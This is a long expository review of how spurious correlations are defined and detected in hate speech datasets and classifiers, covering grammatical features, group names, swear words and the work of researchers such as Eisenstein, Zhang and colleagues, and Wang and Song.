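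In a balanced dataset, the condition means a likelihood ratio of 1. In an unbalanced one, the literal condition gives odd results. With 4,000 hateful and 6,000 non-hateful posts, a construction would need a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to have a hateful share of 50%. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) restates the condition as independence between the feature and the label, which makes more sense.

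All six hard cases are spurious under this definition if their rates differ between the classes at all. That includes slurs, since people also quote, reclaim and argue about them. Gardner and colleagues concede that a cue like "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but a problem if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Most moderators want accurate classification, so the definition is better suited to designing tests of understanding than to deciding what a moderation system may use.

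### Why balancing every feature fails

Gardner and colleagues mostly treat single words as the simple features, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the argument also applies to combinations of words. Take four training reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the data meets the condition. But a model can get every review right by memorising the word pairs. It will then misjudge "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

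By the same reasoning, a correlation between a pair of words and the label is also spurious, so pairs need balancing too, then triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a classifier has nothing left to learn from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough of the useful ones. This matters for linguistic categories because many of them are already combinations of words. "Shut up" is a verb and a particle that are each harmless alone, but a classifier should treat the pair as informative.

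They also argue that default meanings are worth learning. Writers leave most of the context unstated, so readers have to guess the most likely context, and they are usually right to take "amazing" as praise. A slur also has a strong default meaning that context can overturn.

The usual definitions of hate speech create a further difficulty because they list elements that a post must contain. Suppose that a post can be hateful only if it refers to a protected group. Posts that do so must then be hateful more often than average, since the rest are never hateful. The only exception is a dataset in which every post refers to a group. The single-pattern dataset that Parent and colleagues studied comes close, and classifiers trained on it did badly on other data. In any ordinary sample, references to groups will predict the label however carefully researchers collect and annotate the posts. Plural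 nouns and other grammar that people use to refer to groups will share some of that correlation.

### A toy grammar of restaurant reviews

Eisenstein's reply to Gardner and colleagues begins with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. But it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" often reverses it. A definition that treats the two words alike misses this difference.

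To make the point exact, he builds a small grammar in which every sentence has a food, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza is delicious". The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective. Three numbers control how often each kind of sentence occurs.

The first, $\alpha$, links food to sentiment. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each make up $(1+\alpha)/4$ of the sentences, and complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each make up $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive.

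The other two control negation. A positive sentence takes the plain form "is delicious" with probability $\beta_+$, and otherwise the negated form "isn't disappointing". A negative sentence takes the plain form "is disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$, and otherwise the form "isn't delicious". Each part of the sentence is uninformative about the label only under its own condition:

| Part of the sentence | Condition | What it would take |
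|---|---|---|
| Food ("the pizza") | $\alpha = 0$ | Reviewers like pizza and sushi equally |
| Verb ("is" or "isn't") | $\beta_+ = \beta_-$ | Happy and unhappy reviewers use negation equally often |
| Adjective ("delicious") | $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$ | Unhappy reviewers write "isn't delicious" as often as happy ones write "is delicious" |

The conditions become less plausible down the table. Reviewers could well like both foods equally. But if 95% of happy reviewers write "is delicious", the adjective is uninformative only if 95% of unhappy ones write "isn't delicious", and people don't complain that way. All three parts can be uninformative at once only if half of all reviews contain a negation. A larger grammar would add more conditions, so real text will almost never meet them all. The resulting correlations can arise without anyone being biased, whereas Gardner and colleagues attribute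 them to the bias of the people making the dataset.

The grammar also shows that a word's power to predict a label is separate from its effect on the label. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, "pizza" predicts praise, even though swapping it for "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. Swapping "isn't" for "is" always reverses the sentiment, yet "isn't" predicts nothing when all three conditions are met. Eisenstein therefore suggests concentrating on features that predict the label but don't affect it. Finding them requires knowing how changing a feature would affect the label, which can't be learned from counts in a dataset. He concludes that spuriousness can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the subject.

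Writing in capitals is the clearest of the six cases on this view. "SEND THEM HOME" is just as hateful in lower case, so if capitals predict hatefulness, the correlation is spurious, as in the pizza example. Anger, for instance, might lead people both to write hateful things and to use capitals. Group names are harder because the answer depends on what replaces them. Changing "women" to "immigrants" in "I hate women" leaves the sentence hateful, but changing it to "oranges" doesn't. A classifier's output should therefore depend on whether a post attacks a protected group, but not on which one.

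Eisenstein notes that neither approach justifies treating negation as more suspicious than the adjective. In his grammar, the verb and the adjective both affect the label, and developers could balance either one. Many researchers feel that a model shouldn't associate negation itself with a label, since "isn't" has no sentiment of its own and only reverses what follows, but this view needs a separate justification.

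### Counterfactual invariance

The requirement that irrelevant changes make no difference has a formal version, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't influence the decision, such as the dialect of a post, and let $X(z)$ be the text the person would have written had $Z$ been $z$, with everything else the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

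$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for any two values $z$ and $z'$. If someone had expressed the same thought in another dialect, the classifier would have made the same decision.

An invariant classifier would treat a post the same way if only its dialect changed, but no dataset contains both versions of a post, so this can't be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that such a classifier must show in ordinary data, which depend on how the data came about. If the label causes the text, as when a person's hatred leads them to write a hateful post, the classifier must flag harmless posts at the same rate in every dialect, and the same must hold for hateful posts. If the text causes the label, because an annotator reads the post and decides, and some outside factor also influences both dialect and label, the classifier must flag the same share of all posts in every dialect. These two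 requirements generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information without making the classifier invariant.

Hate speech fits both descriptions. De Gibert and colleagues' definition requires a deliberate attack, so the hatred precedes the text, but their labels came from annotators who saw only the text. Eisenstein points out that many language tasks have this ambiguity. The formal definition also takes the choice of $Z$ as given. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst has to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use.

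### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide the features that researchers call spurious into two types. The director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because changing it leaves the sentiment as it was. The word "not" is different. Nobody should judge a sentence by that word alone, but nobody can judge the sentence without knowing whether it is there. They separate the two with a pair of probabilities from the study of causation:

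- **Probability of necessity:** among posts that have both the feature and the label, how likely the label is to change if something else replaces the feature.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among posts that have neither the feature nor the label, how likely the label is to appear if someone puts the feature in.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". Suppose ten other words would fit naturally in place of "women" (the counts here are invented). Eight of them, such as "oranges" and "Mondays", make the sentence harmless, while "immigrants" and "Jews" keep it hateful, so the probability of necessity for "women" in this sentence is 0.8. If "women" is then put into ten harmless sentences, nine of them, such as "I met some neighbours at work", stay harmless, but "I hate oranges" becomes hateful,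 so the probability of sufficiency is 0.1. Both probabilities vary with the sentence, so Joshi and colleagues average them over the contexts in which the feature might occur.

They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which for "women" would be 0.9. They admit that this may make every feature in language spurious, since context can change the effect of nearly any feature. Their view here is close to that of Gardner and colleagues. The probability of necessity is more useful because it shows how a classifier should treat a feature. The classifier should ignore a feature that is neither necessary nor sufficient. If a feature is necessary but not sufficient, the classifier has to use it together with the rest of the post.

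Joshi and colleagues removed one feature at a time from a model's internal representation of pairs of sentences. Accuracy barely changed when they removed a double exclamation mark they had planted in the data, but it fell sharply when they removed the overlap in words between the two sentences, which helps determine the answer. A developer who treats negation like irrelevant punctuation can therefore expect to make the classifier less accurate.

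The test sorts the six cases fairly well, although some of them depend on how a dataset defines hate speech.

**Capitals** are neither necessary nor sufficient.

Negation is often necessary for a sentence's label, whether that label is hateful or not. Deleting "not" from "immigrants are not welcome here" makes a hateful sentence friendly, and deleting it from "immigrants are not criminals" makes a friendly sentence hateful. These effects could cancel out in a dataset, giving negation a likelihood ratio of 1 even though the label often depends on it.

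The phrase "all the" is seldom necessary to make a post hateful. "All the immigrants on this street are thieves" remains an attack without "all". In HateCheck, a collection of hand-built posts for testing classifiers, the template "All [IDENTITY] like them are vile" counts as hateful, while "All cocktails like these are vile" does not. Both contain "all", so the difference in label comes from the noun.

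Plural endings don't affect the label in most posts, such as one thanking people for their tips. They can matter when the definition of hate speech requires an attack on a group. "Immigrants are disgusting" attacks a group, while "that immigrant is disgusting" may attack only one person. The plural ending's probability of necessity is therefore low on average but high in a small set of posts, mostly those that make generic claims.

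**Generic claims** are also often necessary for a post to count as hateful, since changing one into a remark about two particular people can take the post outside the definition of hate speech. But they are far from sufficient. HateCheck labels both "[IDENTITY] are great" and "Artists are parasites to our society" non-hateful, because the first is praise and artists are not a protected group.

Slurs come closest to being sufficient for hate speech. Adding one to a neutral sentence about a neighbour often makes the sentence hateful, but not if the speaker is reclaiming the word or quoting an insult. Slurs are not necessary, because a call to kill every member of a group is hateful whatever the writer calls the group.

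Grammar mostly matters in combination with particular nouns and adjectives. A generic claim that applies a contemptuous adjective to a protected group is hateful, but the same grammar is harmless with a different noun or adjective. A classifier that gives plurals a fixed weight will therefore produce both false positives and false negatives, however accurately the weight reflects the training data.

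Joshi and colleagues' probabilities concern the correct label. Balkır and colleagues applied the same two ideas to the label a classifier gives, so the two labels can be compared. They trained six BERT classifiers, masked words in hateful HateCheck posts, and had a language model fill the gaps with text typical of harmless posts. For a classifier trained on hate labels from Twitter, the sufficiency score was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". Ideally both would be low, since mentioning a group isn't hateful in itself. The same classifier flagged 2% of neutral or positive statements about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

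A classifier trained on the same tweets with broader labels for abuse had low necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and made a different mistake by flagging 37% of insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower. The broader definition explains part of this, since abuse doesn't need a protected target, but insulting an object is hardly abuse under any definition.

### Sorting the most predictive word pieces

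A more direct approach is to ask people to judge each feature. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, used labelled datasets of posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, chosen because their creators had avoided searching for posts by keyword or author. They split the posts into BERT's word pieces, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rarer ones. They then ranked the pieces by their pointwise mutual information with the hateful label, averaged over the platforms, and selected the top 200 for people to annotate.

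Two annotators with backgrounds in linguistics judged whether each piece was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity, with five example posts to help them. This gives four groups:

| | Identity-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | Slurs and stereotyping terms | Swear words, "kill", "disgusting" |
| **Spurious** | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", plural endings |

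Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after the annotators discussed their differences. Some disagreements were slips, but others came from ambiguous fragments or differences of interpretation. In the end they agreed that 122 of the 200 strongest signals of hatefulness were spurious, 40 of them identity-related and 82 not.

The ending "-s" was the most predictive piece overall, ranking third on Reddit and fourth on each of the other platforms. The ending "-es" ranked sixth overall. Both went into the spurious group, along with "-ing" and "-ly".

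The detached "-s" that ranks first is probably often the end of a plural slur, so it may not be strong evidence that plural nouns in general mark hatred. BERT keeps common plurals such as "women", "blacks" and "kids" as single pieces, and they appear separately in the ranking. Ramponi and Tonelli found that the detached endings typically belong to words missing from BERT's vocabulary. Many slurs are rare enough in ordinary text to be among those words. In posts containing them, the ending is a proxy for the slur, which would explain how it can rank first when the plural differences in Zhang's Reddit data were only around 10%.

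Definitions of "spurious" also conflict over the ending "-s". Ramponi and Tonelli define spurious word pieces as ones they wouldn't expect to predict hatefulness, and they argue that such pieces make classifiers less robust on new data. But "-s" was predictive on all four platforms, so it does rather well by the most common standard in Bell and Wang's review, which is whether a correlation holds on new data. A developer could fairly call the ending irrelevant in most posts and still find that it predicts hatefulness across platforms.

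The opposite objection applies to some of the authentic pieces, which include reclaimed slurs. A classifier that treats a reclaimed slur as a reliable sign of hatred will flag friendly conversation, so relying on a word can be harmful even when it is relevant to the task.

The method also has limits for grammar. It judges pieces one at a time, so it cannot represent "all the" or a generic claim, and it cannot support any finding about capitals because the posts were all in lower case. Sorting pieces table by table also can't show what a classifier does with a piece in context. For example, their BERT model wrongly flagged the post "All black people literally go there", and the mistake could come from the identity term, from "all", from "people" or from the three together.

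Automated methods can search for larger patterns, but someone still has to judge the results. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose patterns as small pieces of code, then kept those that predicted a label. On a dataset of toxic comments, the ten patterns they kept included mentions of identity groups, the frequency of second-person pronouns, interjections and derogatory language. Most people would call derogatory language an authentic signal, since it is a large part of what toxicity means. The procedure also picked out sentiment words in film reviews, which Ravuru and Srivastava then describe as what the task measures. They also tested whether the model depends on each pattern, but a classifier can depend on authentic signals as well as spurious ones.

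The table sets the six cases side by side. Under the competency argument, all of them would be spurious if they were uneven.

| | Can changing it alone change the label? | Is it enough by itself? | Ramponi and Tonelli's sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural ending | Sometimes, if it makes the target a group | No | Spurious |
| "All the" | Seldom | No | Not a single piece |
| Negation | Often, in either direction | No | "Not" isn't on the spurious list |
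| Capitals | No | No | Removed before the analysis |
| Slur | Often | Often, unless reclaimed or quoted | Authentic |
| Generic claim | Often | No | Not a single piece |

### One platform, fair treatment and new platforms

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) observe in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that any correlation is traditionally admissible in purely predictive work. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so someone could use the brightness of the night to predict the tide even though it doesn't cause the tide. A moderator who wants as few mistakes as possible on one platform can likewise treat capitals as useful evidence if angry people there reliably write in them.

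How useful a grammatical construction is as evidence depends on the rest of the post. Suppose a construction has a likelihood ratio of 3 on the platform and adds information that the other words don't. If hateful posts are as rare as in the random tweets, the construction alone doesn't justify removing a post. But if the rest of the post already suggests a 40% chance that it is hateful, the construction raises this to 67%. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.6, like the one for quantity words in ElSherief and colleagues' data, raises it to 52%, just over a threshold of 50%. Weak grammatical evidence would therefore change how borderline posts are classified, and on average it would make those classifications more accurate, provided that the ratio came from a random sample of the platform's posts and not from a keyword search.

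The people a classifier flags may see the correlation differently. Suppose the construction occurs in 2% of harmless posts overall, but in 10% of those by a minority who write 5% of the harmless posts. It then occurs in about 1.6% of everyone else's. A rule that flagged the construction would wrongly flag the minority about six times as often, yet this would barely affect the platform's overall accuracy. For a moderator who wants equal treatment, the correlation is unacceptable even though it is real and stable. Bell and Wang make the same point about toxicity. Minority groups attract a great deal of abuse, so mentions of them predict it, and a classifier that learns this will penalise people for harmlessly mentioning their own group.

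Limiting a classifier to features a person would use doesn't rule out spurious correlations. Annotators have misjudged African American English as hateful, so a classifier that imitated them closely would also treat the dialect as evidence of hate. A stricter standard would be whether a moderator could give the feature as a reason to the person whose post was removed. Most platforms' rules would let the moderator cite a slur against a neighbour, but none would let them cite heavy use of plurals, so a plural could count only as part of an attack on a group.

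A developer who wants to use the classifier on another platform has to consider which correlations could change. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that detects a medical condition from doctors' notes collected at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting marks, and its accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training data. Platforms also differ in their mix of hateful posts and in how their users write. Eisenstein argues that a linguistic form's frequency is more likely to change between settings than its meaning. Negation should still reverse the meaning of a sentence on a new platform, but its rate in hateful posts may differ, and so may the rate of capitals.

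A claim that a correlation is portable also needs to specify which datasets it
 covers. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, and that researchers rarely say which ones they have in mind. The correlation between slurs and the hate speech label may carry over well from one general forum to another, but poorly to a forum where members of the targeted group talk among themselves.

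The same feature can therefore be good evidence for one purpose and spurious for another, and the purposes can conflict. When Ramponi and Tonelli masked the identity-related spurious words during training, false positives on posts mentioning those identities fell by about half on average, but the classifiers' overall performance also fell slightly on both familiar and unfamiliar platforms.

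## Whether classifiers rely on uneven constructions

An uneven construction can mislead a classifier only if the classifier's scores depend on it. Counts from the dataset can't show whether they do, because a classifier may ignore a strong correlation or rely heavily on a weak one. Experiments so far suggest that classifiers depend much more on swear words and group names than on grammar, but few experiments have tested grammar directly.

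### From likelihood ratio to weight

The simplest case is naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence. It starts from the log-odds of hate speech, the natural logarithm of the ratio of hateful posts to other posts. For each feature in a post, it adds the logarithm of that feature's likelihood ratio, so a construction with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the training data adds ln 3, or about 1.10.

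Suppose a developer uses this classifier on a platform where 5% of posts are hateful and the construction is equally common in hateful and harmless posts. The log-odds start at ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. The construction raises them to −1.85, a probability of about 14%, although only 5% of posts containing it are hateful.

Naive Bayes also counts the same evidence twice. Suppose half of the hateful training posts contain an insult, compared with 10% of the non-hateful ones, and the construction occurs in 11% of posts with an insult and 1% of posts without one, whatever their label. The construction then occurs in 6% of hateful posts and 2% of non-hateful ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3, but only because it tends to accompany insults. Once we know whether a post contains an insult, the construction adds no information about whether the post is hateful. Naive Bayes still multiplies the odds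 by 5 for the insult and by 3 for the construction. On the platform above, it would give a post with both a 44% chance of being hateful, when the correct figure is 21%.

Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so with enough data it would give this construction a weight close to zero. But most training programs penalise large weights, which tends to shift a little of the insult's weight onto features that occur with it. Even then, the construction's weight can be far smaller than its likelihood ratio suggests.

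Neural networks such as BERT build their own features, but the same logic applies. In standard training, the correction that a post causes is proportional to the gap between its predicted probability and its label. A hateful post full of slurs may already score 0.98, which leaves a gap of 0.02. A hateful post without slurs may score 0.60, and its gap of 0.40 causes a correction twenty times as large, which applies to whatever other features the post has. A grammatical shortcut is therefore most useful to the network in posts with no obviously hateful words. It hardly matters in a post with better evidence, since adding 1.10 to the log-odds of a post at 0.98 only raises its probability to 0.99.

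### Phrase patterns in nine datasets

*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) describes a way to find grammatical shortcuts to test. A program learns a grammar from raw sentences, without any parsed examples. The grammar has 96 categories, which have numbers instead of names. The program adjusts the probabilities of the rules for combining these categories until the grammar makes the training sentences as likely as possible, then picks the most likely tree for each sentence. Every phrase in a tree is a pattern that could be a shortcut.

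The program first uses the labels in the next step, when it scores each pattern by its mutual information with the label. Mutual information is the average of pointwise mutual information over the four combinations of pattern (present or absent) and label (hateful or not), weighted by how often each combination occurs. A pattern must therefore be fairly common as well as uneven across the labels to score highly.

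Friedman and colleagues looked for such patterns in datasets outside hate speech. In film reviews, one of the categories consisted of lengths of time, and negative reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention how long the film was. In a set of subjective and objective sentences, phrases like "the film" were associated with the subjective label and "his wife" with the objective one, because the dataset's makers had taken subjective sentences from reviews and objective ones from plot summaries. The researchers also used the patterns to find groups of test examples on which ordinary classifiers fail, so at least some of these shortcuts affect predictions.

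Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, applied the method to nine English hate speech datasets, including the Stormfront sentences and the 2017 tweets. They examined 180 patterns and found four main types among those associated with the hateful label:

| Type | Share of patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute expressions | 8.8% | "all the", "any other" |
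| Hashtag before an insult | 7.2% | "#Liar", "#Thief" |
| Aggressive actions | 6.7% | "kill yourself" |
| All capitals | 2.8% | "HAVE NEVER" |

These types cover only about a quarter of the patterns, and the rest have no common theme. Some, such as "kill yourself", are good evidence of abuse and so aren't spurious by most definitions. Many of the others are closer to topics than to grammar. In HASOC19, a dataset from a 2019 competition, phrases from one category, such as "Trump is" and "ban this world cup", occurred in 557 hateful sentences and 19 non-hateful ones. Several phrases in this dataset apparently come from complaints about rain at that year's Cricket World Cup. The method also groups phrases that already occur mostly with the same label, so the totals are more lopsided than they would be for the whole category.

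### Relative spuriousness

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much the patterns affected classifiers. They trained a BERT classifier on each dataset and compared its reaction to a pattern with the average reaction of all nine classifiers. Let $D$ be the average fall in the predicted probability of the hateful label when the pattern is absent from hateful posts that originally had it. The relative spuriousness of the pattern is

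$$\text{RS} = D_{\text{local}} - D_{\text{global}}$$

where $D_{\text{local}}$ comes from the classifier trained on the dataset in question and $D_{\text{global}}$ from the average of the nine. The idea is that a quirk of one dataset should affect the classifier trained on it but hardly affect the others.

Suppose that removing a phrase lowers the local classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.63 and does not change the other eight classifiers' probabilities (these numbers are invented). The local fall is 0.27, and the average fall across all nine classifiers is 0.03. The relative spuriousness is the difference, 0.24, which is just above the cut-off of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used to select patterns for correction.

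Most of the real patterns scored between 0 and 0.2, and many were close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these patterns barely affect the classifiers, however strongly they correlate with the label. Their explanation is that the patterns seldom have a hateful meaning, and that a model such as BERT, which has already learned a lot about language from other text, can partly ignore them. This explanation fits the mechanism above, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

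But a classifier can rely on a pattern even when the pattern's score is low. If removing the phrase lowered the probability by 0.27 in all nine classifiers, its relative spuriousness would be zero, although every classifier relied on it. The conclusion is safest for phrases found in only one dataset, such as those about the World Cup. It is weaker for "all the", which could plausibly accompany generalisations about groups in several datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that the patterns differed between datasets, which supports their reading. Even so, a difference of 0.15 could still change how a classifier labels a borderline post.

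Group names had a much larger effect in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues masked the identity words in four harmless Stormfront sentences that the original classifier had wrongly flagged, such as "I wonder if one of these guys is a Jew", and the predicted probability changed by 0.76 on average. This figure can't be fairly compared with the grammar results, because the four sentences were all mistakes that the paper's method had corrected, and it is a plain change in probability with no global average subtracted. It still shows that a single word can decide a classification, which none of the grammar results show for a construction.

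### Dialect grammar and swear words

If classifiers relied heavily on grammar, the grammar of African American English should raise their scores, since posts in the dialect often carry hateful or offensive labels in training data. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained one BERT classifier on tweets that Davidson and colleagues released in 2017 and another on 50,487 tweets from a dataset by Antigoni Founta and colleagues. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that a separate model had judged at least 90% likely to be in African American English.

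To find particular constructions, they made lists of phrases in four grammatical categories. Auxiliary verbs include "they was" and "finna" (about to). Aspectual markers show how an action extends over time, as in "he be working out", which means he works out regularly. Preverbal markers include "ain't" and "he done". The fourth category, syntactic properties, consists mostly of double negatives, such as "can't nobody".

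| | Tweets | Founta classifier: hate | Founta classifier: abusive | Davidson classifier: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 50,000 | 5.4% | 19.9% | 28.5% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4,169 | 5.6% | 20.7% | 28.3% |
| Aspectual markers | 1,211 | 5.3% | 21.5% | 27.9% |
| Preverbal markers | 1,893 | 5.5% | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Syntactic properties | 138 | 2.2% | 20.3% | 25.4% |

The rates hardly differ. With 1,211 tweets, chance alone could move a rate of about 5% by roughly 1.3 percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore consistent with a small effect in the first three categories, but not with a doubling or tripling of the hate rate. They are weak evidence about syntactic properties, where the hate rate of 2.2% represents three tweets.

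Swear words had a much clearer effect. In about 6,000 of the tweets that contained swear words, Harris and colleagues replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning. The Founta classifier's hate rate fell from 27.9% to 5.5%, and its abusive rate fell from 67.8% to 51.0%. The Davidson classifier's offensive rate fell from 96.2% to 64.1%. In one tweet about a stranger, changing "ass" to "butt" changed the label from offensive to normal.

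Each classifier still gave more than half of the reworded tweets a negative label. Faulty replacements may explain some of these labels, since in a manual check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept the same meaning. Other vocabulary, the dialect as a whole and genuinely rude content could also contribute.

The 50,000 tweets had no human hate speech labels, so these are flagging rates rather than false positive rates. Harris and colleagues argue that few of the tweets were likely to be hateful, since Twitter moderates posts and these were still online. More seriously, they compared some African American English tweets with a larger set in the same dialect, so a tweet without any of the listed phrases may still leave out "is" or use the dialect's spelling. The results therefore show that these phrases add little to the effect of the rest of the dialect, but they don't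 show whether the dialect's grammar affects the classifiers. Testing that would require comparing the tweets with versions in standard grammar, which Harris and colleagues recommend as future work.

### Single words as the whole input

Gardner and colleagues got a larger effect from ordinary words by removing all other evidence. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. SNLI, a large dataset for this task, labels each sentence pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. RTE is a much smaller dataset for the same task.

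For each label, they ranked words by the statistical evidence that the word was more common under that label than expected. They took the top 50 and bottom 50 words, ignoring any that occurred fewer than 20 times. Many of the uneven words look harmless. "For" and "to" were most strongly associated with neutral, and "there" with entailment.

The researchers gave a trained model one word at a time, first in place of the first sentence and then in place of the second, with the other left empty. They compared the average probability of the label for the two sets of words:

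| Dataset and label | Top 50 words compared with bottom 50 |
|---|---|
| RTE, entailment | +2.2 percentage points |
| SNLI, neutral | +7.9 points |
| SNLI, contradiction | +12.5 points |
| SNLI, entailment | +14.7 points |

The models had therefore learned the unevenness of very common words too. Gardner and colleagues think the effect was smaller for RTE because it has about a hundredth as much training data. They also warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

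These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. The uneven feature can have its full effect in a one-word input because no other words influence the prediction, while a real post usually contains other words that matter more. The effect should be intermediate in short posts with little content, such as the reply "all of them", where a classifier has almost nothing but grammar to use.

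### A test that isolates the construction

The most convincing test would use pairs of posts that differ only in the construction. For verb-particle constructions, a harmless pair could be "The council threw out the proposal" and "The council rejected the proposal", and a hateful pair could be "Throw out every immigrant" and "Expel every immigrant". People would first check that both posts in each pair deserve the same label. Any consistent difference between the classifier's scores for the two versions would then be a mistake.

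Such pairs also change the vocabulary, so the test would need many different verbs to separate the effect of the category from the effects of individual verbs. It would also need control pairs that swap one plain verb for another, such as "rejected" and "dismissed", because almost any edit can change a score. When Harris and colleagues removed swear words from tweets, the Founta classifier changed its label for 217 of them from abusive to hate.

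The result is best expressed as a change in log-odds, which can be compared with the training data. Suppose the verb-particle versions score 0.3 higher on average and the control swaps make a difference of 0.1, leaving a net effect of 0.2. If the likelihood ratio in the training data was 3, naive Bayes would add 1.10, so the classifier is using less than a fifth of that. The share of harmless pairs in which only one version crosses the threshold would show how much this matters to users.

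To test whether the imbalance caused the difference, a developer could retrain the model on data in which the construction is equally common in both classes. If the difference disappears, the classifier had learned it from the uneven data. If it remains, it probably comes from the model's pretraining text, and rebalancing the dataset won't help.

No published test of this kind seems to exist for grammatical categories in hate speech data. The closest equivalents are functional tests, which check one ability at a time.

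Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known test suite, partly because ordinary test posts share the biases of the training posts. They first reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil society organisations. The suite has 3,728 short posts in 29 tests, which cover slurs, profanity, unusual spelling and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, among other things. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends most of the tests to ten other languages. Both suites include harmless posts that share words with hateful ones, so a classifier that relies on those words will fail.

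HateCheck also links many of its posts into pairs, including 1,446 in which both posts have the same label. Each of these pairs matches a plain statement with a variant, such as one with altered spelling. But the variants were not chosen to test constructions that are uneven in a particular training set, so a classifier that scores well on HateCheck could still rely on an uneven construction.

### What identity swaps reveal about grammar

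HateCheck is better suited to the reverse experiment, which keeps the grammar fixed and changes the group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used 421 HateCheck sentence templates, each with versions for the same seven groups. In September 2026 they gave the whole suite, including these templates, to four language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' overall balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and on non-hateful posts, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%.

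Yet changing only the group changed Hy4's label in 10.5% of the hateful templates, DeepSeek's in 6.2%, GLM's in 2.2% and MiniMax's in 0.9%. Most of this inconsistency involved women. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

The models' explanations suggest that the noun affected how they interpreted the grammar. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. GLM described a threat to murder "that woman" as frustration with one person and a threat to murder "that trans person" as hate speech. "Like you" and "that" were the same in both versions. Wang and Song caution that such explanations may not describe what happens inside a model. But the labels also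 changed with the noun, and often still did after the researchers added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic.

Testing grammar on only one target group could therefore give a misleading result. If "like you" makes a model less likely to label posts about women as hateful but doesn't change how it labels posts about Muslims, the average effect across all groups will be small, and a test using only posts about Muslims will show no effect.

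Wang and Song's results also show why matched sentences matter. GLM had a false positive rate of 10.4% on all the non-hateful posts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on those posts were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On matched templates, the gap between Black people and the other groups shrank to 3.6 points. Harris and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because tweets that contain a construction may differ in many other ways from tweets that don't.

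### Grammatical shortcuts in newer language models

Language models can learn grammatical shortcuts if the training data makes them strong enough. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model already trained on 3 trillion word pieces, and trained them further on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, all facts about which country a place is in had one structure, and all facts about genres had another.

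The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when the facts had their usual structure. When the researchers put facts of one kind into a structure that belonged to another, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when they kept the usual structure but replaced key words with their opposites, so the models apparently relied more on the structure than on some of the words. But accuracy dropped to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the same structure.

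This experiment contradicts any general claim that pretrained models ignore grammar. But each kind of fact had its own structure, a far stronger correlation than a likelihood ratio of 3, let alone the 1.6 for quantity words in hate speech. The facts also contained few other cues to tell them apart, whereas hateful posts often contain insults. The experiment shows what a model can learn from extreme data. A hate speech dataset in which every post of one class came from a single template might have a similar effect.

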